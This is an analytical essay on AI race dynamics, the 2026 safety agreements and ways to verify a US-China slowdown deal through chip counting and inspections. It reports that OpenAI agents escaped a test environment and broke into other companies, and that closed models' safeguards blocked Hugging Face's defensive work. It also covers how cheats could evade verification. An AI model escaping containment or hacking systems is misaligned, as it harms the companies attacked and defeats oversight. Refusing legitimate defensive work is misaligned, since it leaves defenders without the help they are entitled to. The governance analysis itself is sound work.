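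Companies may weigh all this differently from people. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other.

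For two evenly matched firms, pacing forever is better than racing forever if the rate of disaster exceeds the profit growth lost by pacing. If racing together would raise their profits at a rate of 50% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing reduces that growth by 25 percentage points. The firms would then prefer to pace only if the disaster rate exceeded about 25% a year. That is a high rate, but Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

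### Five things that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote when all three were at OpenAI and the race was much gentler. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies could go on competing in every other way. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating pays if

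*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of exploiting a cooperative rival and *d* of mutual defection. Cooperation becomes more attractive if *p*, *a* or *b* rises, or if *c* or *d* falls. Askell and colleagues call these conditions high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

Shared downside, the harm that everyone suffers if nobody is careful, has probably changed the most in favour of cooperation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused part of its model development. Similar scares have brought competitors together before. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example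 of the American nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts instead that "warning shots" will not slow an AGI race, because the prize for winning is still as large. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against this, but it was partial and involved only one company.

Society would gain a lot from a joint slowdown, but it is less clear that the companies would. A developer that slows down together with its rivals keeps its position and avoids a disaster. However, investors have put in money expecting fast progress, and a slowdown would delay the income that is supposed to pay for the data centres. Axios reported in July that expectations about AI support roughly 40% of the stock market.

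Trust is still low, despite September's show of unity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Askell and colleagues expect both trust and distrust to be self-reinforcing, which makes early, visible acts of restraint more valuable than statements.

Exposure is high. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. Small reductions in exposure could matter a great deal. In the 50% row of the table above, raising the payoff of the developer left behind from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the confidence it needs from 75% to 50%. Regulators can sometimes remove exposure altogether. When the European Union banned lead solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied did not risk losing sales there to those that didn't, because noncompliant products could not be sold there. A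 safety standard for selling AI models could work the same way, though it would do little about a foreign rival's military or a model that a company uses only internally.

Of the factors that affect cooperation, the advantage from cheating looks the least favorable. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs won't fit. But a developer that secretly continued its work during a pause could gain a great deal, and even more now that AI helps build its successors. Askell and colleagues warned in a footnote that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once.

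### When knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found, counterintuitively, that letting rivals see how far along the others are could increase the danger. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster 0 to everyone, and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

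In a race between two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because the leader knows exactly how many precautions it can take and still win. A leader who is ahead by only 0.3 takes just 30% of full precautions.

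Two other results bear on Grace's argument. Halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, so rivals are much safer when they mind losing less. Having five teams instead of two raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60%, which supports her emphasis on the small number of actors and makes Yudkowsky's prediction more worrying. The finding about information has an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know every team's strength than to know only their own, though complete ignorance is safer still.

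Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The two results are compatible. The teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so they can't retaliate, and knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, so they can use information about each other to deter cheating. Openness is therefore most useful to developers that already have an agreement to protect. Ideally, each would learn whether the other had kept to the limit without learning how close the race was.

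### One round for everything

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that the race to AGI will remain a prisoner's dilemma, while most global problems get easier with time. Countries that overfish, for example, meet again every season and can punish each other. They can all see the catch shrinking, and none of them benefits from an empty sea. Eventually, restraint becomes each country's best choice as long as the others show restraint too.

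With AGI, act65 sees none of these helpful changes. A lead grows with use instead of running out, whoever gets there first may lock in the result, and outsiders can't easily see either a rival's progress or a failure of its safety methods. Nuclear weapons also offered a huge prize, but a country could survive a first strike and retaliate, its rivals could detect its tests, and diplomats had decades to negotiate treaties. If one country reached a controllable superintelligence first, its rival might be unable to retaliate.

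The post also contains a good reply to its own argument, which is that a developer wins the prize only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If a lone racer will probably lose control, its expected payoff is close to the worst outcome, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The dilemma lasts only while both sides believe they can win by racing.

The game probably also has more than one round. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a race to stay ahead that has no finish line. Even if there is one, developers take many visible steps before they reach it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows that fear of disaster could produce cooperation before a race begins, as a RAND Corporation model suggests, but not once it is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are already developing AI still stop if the risk is high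 enough. The results differ mostly because a pause by the leader in their model gives safety research time to catch up, whereas waiting makes nobody safer in *Strategic Preemption*.

The one-shot objection is strongest when a developer seems close to a decisive lead, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hold back now. Doubt about whether anyone can reach that point makes restraint easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the technical uncertainty halves the threshold at which evenly matched states will keep to a mutual pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. The confident forecasts of November 2026 may therefore have made a pause harder to sustain, unless they also led people to think that losing control would be worse than they had thought.

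## What developers and states have agreed so far

AI developers and governments made or proposed more than half a dozen agreements between May and December 2026. None limits how fast anyone may build stronger AI. They mostly deal with testing, internal controls and warnings about accidents. These measures burden the parties much less than slowing down would.

### Promises a company makes alone

Anthropic, acting alone, made the commitment that came closest to limiting the pace of AI development. Under its 2023 safety policy, it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics still held this against it in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing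 winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

No outsider could have enforced the old promise, because Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and was free to rewrite it. The promise was also a poor fit for a prisoner's dilemma, since a rival that expects Anthropic to stop regardless has no reason to stop too. In a stag hunt, though, evidence that one developer will hold back makes it safer for the others to hold back, so dropping the promise removed some of that evidence. A promise to pause if the others pause would work better in both games, but a company can make that promise only if it can see what the others are doing.

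Companies can also slow down without having promised to. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This is evidence that companies can hold back despite competition. But rivals can't plan around a pause that OpenAI can start and end whenever it chooses.

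### Government testing before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the models' abilities and security before their public release. In June a presidential order set a 30-day window for government access before a release. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described this as a compromise between an early draft that allowed up to 90 days and the companies' request for 14 days.

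The government also put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before letting them return (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). This was probably the firmest restraint placed on a frontier developer in 2026, and it did not depend on the company's agreement.

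On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a regular framework for reviewing models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the details. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. There is a good reason for secrecy if publishing the tests would show people how to misuse a model. But secrecy also means that nobody outside the process, including the Chinese government, can tell what a model has to pass or whether one has failed.

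### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. The six were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

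1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

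The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The text has fewer than 400 words and no stated mechanism for holding a company liable if it breaks its commitments, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Éric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, though he thought companies could not simply ignore a public code while calls for regulation were growing.

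Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed it. No Chinese company joined it either.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the White House and the six companies set one. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

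Under the accord, each developer chooses its own auditor and has to meet only minimum standards that are internal to the company, so the audits are only as demanding as those standards. Financial auditors, by contrast, apply accounting rules that the company did not write. The regular meetings might produce a stricter common standard, but the signatories have not announced one so far.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team can do little if executives ignore it, but an auditor who reports to independent directors can take concerns directly to those directors.

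The accord's history partly supports Grace's view that a few powerful people could settle things by talking. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg had the idea during a conversation at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and circulated a draft before the lunch the following week. But the signatories gave up very little. A company whose models break into other firms faces lawsuits and embarrassment whatever its rivals do, so it already has good reason to prevent this. The accord is therefore weak evidence about whether the same people could agree to something that each would later want to break.

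### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or fix prices. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models could look like a limit on output, even if their only motive was safety.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

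The subscribers may find this hard to prove. Rivals can lawfully reach the same decision independently, so American courts usually want evidence that they agreed. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and the risk of one gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to their counterparts at rival companies. A company that doesn't want to slow down can also use that risk as a respectable excuse.

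The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The argument against an exemption is that companies might use it to protect collusion unrelated to safety. With guidance, regulators would say in advance which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. This would reassure companies that want to share incident reports or testing methods, though such sharing is fairly easy to defend anyway. It would help less with a joint pause, because customers could still sue.

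Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a pause that the chief executives of four AI companies agree on among themselves. It would be a much smaller obstacle if the US government ordered the slowdown, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

### Washington and Beijing

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces official talks on AI between the two governments to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue between their governments.

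Talks between the United States and China produced their first concrete result at the two countries' Washington summit in September. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. China confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

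A channel of this kind may work for some accidents, even though it does not restrict what either country builds and neither can easily tell when the other has kept quiet about an accident. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by mistake, both governments want China to know it was a mistake, so the United States gains by reporting it. A country has less reason to report an accident that stays within its borders, because doing so would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret model.

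The leaders described their positions differently. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

The gap remained when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi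 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side explained how the agreement would work.

This could be innocent, since vague words let each leader present the talks as a success at home, and negotiators often settle principles before details. But when a promise appears only in one side's account, it is very hard to show that anyone has broken it, because nobody can establish what was promised. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on. Until the two governments write down which they mean, an inspector could not check whether they were complying.

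### Wider coalitions

Other countries have asked for more, usually without the United States and China, the two that matter most. On September 21, over 20 governments, including those of Germany and Canada, signed a declaration asking for mandatory tests and outside reviews of the most advanced models, New Vision reports. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

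China has been gathering its own partners. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing nations as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model host Hugging Face, gave the council an example. OpenAI's agents had hacked his company that summer. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. Countries and companies with similar worries might see an agreement that let only a few control the best AI as more dangerous than no agreement.

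Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not sign. Companies can choose which voluntary agreements to join. Google and Meta had signed in Washington, while Microsoft signed only in Paris.

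Two later initiatives were still only proposals in early December. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to continue the work. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include them, but the group works by consensus, so either could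 weaken the text or block it.

At the Security Council, Amodei suggested building up in stages. Countries would begin with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing instead agreed on the alert channel first, and neither the channel nor the Paris Call included a way for the parties to check each other.

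### Does it take a crisis?

In March 2026, before any of these agreements, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), predicted that diplomacy would achieve little. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training processes, and that countries further behind fear losing access to the technology. The paper concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis has made the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore.

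On this account, a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them. The earlier arithmetic on racing suggests that a crisis could also change the parties' incentives. A disaster raises every party's estimate of the harm from carelessness, and each party knows that the others have seen it too. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and give the parties some of the confidence in each other that a stag hunt requires, but it would not make cheating easier to detect.

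The paper draws on past crises. The Chernobyl accident led to international norms on nuclear safety, the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks, and governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies after the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017. The paper treats the response to COVID-19 as a warning, because countries faced the same emergency but responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to preparation, arguing that governments do better when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. They therefore recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, giving national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and setting up back-channels between rivals.

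These examples are weaker evidence than they first appear, because nobody had to give up a lead in a contest they thought decisive to make reactors safer or banks hold more capital. Restraint also doesn't always require a disaster. The biologists at Asilomar wrote rules for genetic engineering without one, and many countries have avoided human cloning even though it has never harmed anyone.

The July 2026 incidents offer a small test of one of the paper's crisis scenarios, in which a model failure reveals that people had less control than they thought. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. The White House talks on model reviews followed in August, and the US–China channel and the accord followed in September. The accord's clause about models that hack other systems closely matches what had just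 happened, and Mascellino connects the two.

However, this explanation can't account for several earlier steps. The companies' testing agreement and the plan for a US–China dialogue date from May, and the order on government access dates from June. CGTN attributes the June order to concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. In that case, officials acted on what a model might do, before the July break-ins.

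The White House had other reasons to act in September. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and data centres had become unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The incidents may have contributed to those worries, so these explanations overlap. The incidents probably influenced what the accord covered, but it is much harder to say whether there would have been an accord without them.

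Defenders of the crisis argument can reply that the July incidents were too mild to count, since they did not freeze markets or kill anyone. That may be right, but if they explain every weak response this way, no event could count against their argument. The paper's claim about preparation is easier to test. The incident channel is the sort of back-channel the paper recommends, but the two governments have not yet said publicly when they would use it.

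A larger incident might also push the two countries apart. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the new channel to say it was an accident. But Washington would say the same if it had ordered the attack, so Beijing would need some other reason to believe the claim.

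## Whether a deal between states could be checked and accepted

None of the agreements reached by December 2026 slows AI development. The most detailed proposal for an agreement that would do so is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes year by year how the United States and China strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the American government chooses wisely, while every other government behaves as it would in real life and cheats when it would benefit from cheating.

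### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the plan's four principles, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, explained to 80,000 Hours. The first is to buy time by forbidding companies to let AI automate AI research at full speed. The second is open research, under which companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues for this in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

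The third principle is to spread AI broadly, so that several companies in several countries reach similar levels. Kokotajlo thinks this would follow from the first two, since laggards catch up when the leaders publish their methods and stop accelerating. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, says that from the early 2030s companies would train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use huge numbers of these systems for alignment work before developing more capable ones.

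The AI Futures Project does not expect such a deal to happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, and that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports slightly lower odds of 3–15% from the individual authors, and cites their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo argues that the alternatives are worse, because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race goes on.

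### Counting the chips

A treaty that limits AI needs something that states can count. Specialised chips are a better choice than algorithms, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, while anyone can copy an algorithm. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that states could verify now or soon.

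Plan A begins with new chips, because a count of existing chips would soon be out of date if new ones could go untracked. Only a few companies design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make them, mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China. Auditors from both sides would work in the factories and make sure that every chip goes to a licensed buyer.

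The two governments would next look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that need as much electricity as a city, and inspectors would use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for at least 98.5% of the chips. Each side would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can visit, and the auditors would install devices to monitor what the chips do. According to Astral Codex Ten, those devices would take one to two years to develop.

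Outsiders can already do part of the counting without anyone's permission. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia, with satellite images and estimates of each site's power and computing capacity. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with company announcements and official construction timelines, and found that they did not always match. But satellite images show a building and its power supply, not the number of chips inside, and they would miss a few thousand chips in an ordinary office block. The 98.5% figure depends on inspectors getting honest sales records, and nobody has tried this against a government that was hiding chips.

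### What the missing chips could do

In the worst case, one government holds all of the missing 1.5% and secretly uses it to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo guesses that research with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast. A steeper estimate, also from his project, is a fifth as fast. Extrapolating from these estimates, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would run about 7 or 19 times slower than one with all of them. If a project with all the chips could get from automated research to superintelligence in a year, the secret one would need between 7 and 19 years. The AI Futures Project's own estimate, somewhat more than a decade, is within that range.

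The secret project in the scenario is smaller, with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) when the world has about 200 million. By the same arithmetic, it would need at least 17 years.

Open research helps a secret project, whose researchers can read everyone else's discoveries. Plan A is meant to limit this by getting most of its progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, since a small project can't copy a large stock of chips. But algorithms would still improve somewhat. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, counting chips no longer works, because anyone could be hiding the few chips needed. Astral Codex Ten therefore treats the deal as temporary, lasting perhaps a couple of decades.

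### Watching what the chips do

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Plan A divides data centres into those that do research and those that only serve customers. In the research centres, monitors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland would make sure that all activity is logged and published. The centres that serve customers could keep their work private, but inspectors would need to be sure that nobody was training a model there.

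A deal could restrict training while still allowing chatbots to run by slowing the connections between racks of chips. Chips that are training a model together constantly exchange huge updates, while a chatbot's answer is a small amount of text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day. A cheat could get around this by compressing the updates and sending them less often. On one rough calculation, the racks would then spend about 50 minutes sending data for every 5 minutes of work, making training only about ten times slower. Nobody has published a test of these methods at the scale of a frontier model, so the real slowdown might be much greater.

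A second check is to rerun some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes devices called network taps, which record the traffic in a data centre. The operator commits to the records in advance, so it cannot alter them later. Inspectors then pick some of the records at random and repeat the computation on an isolated machine, and if the result differs, the chips were doing something else.

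Random checks can work even if they are rare. If inspectors rerun one computation in a thousand, an operator who cheats a thousand times has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who cheats 5,000 times has a chance above 99%. Training a large model would take far more than 5,000 illicit computations if the rules limit the size of each one.

It is harder to decide who should own the machine that reruns the computation. A machine owned by the inspectors could leak a company's methods or its customers' data, but if the company owns the machine, the inspectors can't be sure which program it is running. Cryptographic proofs could in principle satisfy both sides, but in one recent experiment with small models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation.

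Much of the hardware does not exist yet. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, including whether the light in a fibre-optic cable stays strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He wants a demonstration on a data centre that only serves customers. Another proposed safeguard is to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that no half-trained model can build up there. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A simpler setup with no storage drives in the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

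Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, leaks and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It concluded that, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These views are compatible, because the "one to two years" estimate is for a well-funded programme that nobody has begun. Money should not be the obstacle, since Kokotajlo estimates that the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

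### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, a sympathetic critic, raises the more serious technical objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He points out that the plan holds back software while the stock of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, the race would restart with all those chips. On the steeper of the two rules above, a transition that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Kokotajlo's gentler rule, it would still take only about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using every technique that the two governments had studied and banned.

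This is why Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Kokotajlo calls the arrangement a fail-safe and says the plan could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres if it cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Here, the same fear makes a country less likely to punish cheating, because the punishment is itself an attack. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, along with the factories and robots that depend on them.

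China would also come out of the exchange weaker. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a protected reserve that matches what it had before the deal, and the United States holds 80% of these reserves to China's 8%. Destroying everything else would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. The reserves are meant to assure the United States that it can regain its lead, but they also give China a strong reason not to start the exchange.

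*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the warning of a runaway AI project would have to come from experts. These experts are notorious for disagreeing, and they would first need to agree that such a project was, or might be, under way. A government that is unsure and has days to decide will probably wait, so the punishment is least credible in the ambiguous cases that a careful cheat would aim for.

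Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. It would then be less dangerous if the deal collapsed, and governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to demolish data centres worth trillions. However, better software leaks to secret projects much more easily than chips do. He leans towards starting this way but isn't certain, and he still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover overall.

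### Halting instead of slowing

MIRI, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants to halt its development. Its researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with treaty text and commentary. States would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and hold off on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The draft also sets out stages by which governments could reach such an agreement.

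A halt and Plan A both need the first half of the verification chain, because both depend on finding the chips. A halt needs less of the second half, because inspectors don't have to judge which new training methods are safe. Under Plan A, they have to do this continually. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve the method, but American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents shout at each other until both countries ban it.

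A critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could keep up with such cases. He imagines an Indian company whose new training method makes its model subtly smarter. American officials have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time they react, European and American companies have copied the method. He thinks governments could at most halve the speed of software progress this way. Governments are better at controlling physical objects such as chips, factories and the machines that equip them. He would therefore destroy most of these, and expects rebuilding the industry would take 10–20 years if the deal failed.

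The AI Futures Project replied that a halt might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is secret projects, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world with no legal data centres but gives little advantage in a world full of them. It also expects any treaty to end eventually, as the START agreements on nuclear weapons did after about three decades and the 2015 deal with Iran did within a few years. If a pause is going to end anyway, the project would rather use the time to have capable AI work on alignment. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the project as saying that a halt is the better choice if the deal is stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety.

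The disagreement depends on forecasts of how long rival governments can keep a promise and how useful AI will be for making AI safe. The AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance of failure within a decade, which is a reason for its impatience. But it is also a reason to avoid building the chips that would make failure so dangerous, and on this point the case for a halt is stronger.

### Who gains from a slowdown

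Better monitoring would not persuade a government to accept terms it dislikes. Friedman thinks the AI Futures Project has mistaken a shared interest for agreement on terms. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who sets the limits. Plan A offers Beijing American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead protected the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by inspectors.

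The Washington think tank IFP takes the risks of automated AI research seriously and recommends that American intelligence agencies learn to monitor computing power abroad. In the same list, it also recommends that the government tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Even Davidson, who supports much of Plan A, worries that if the deal collapsed, China would be in a far stronger position to win a race. He wants a version that keeps today's balance of power.

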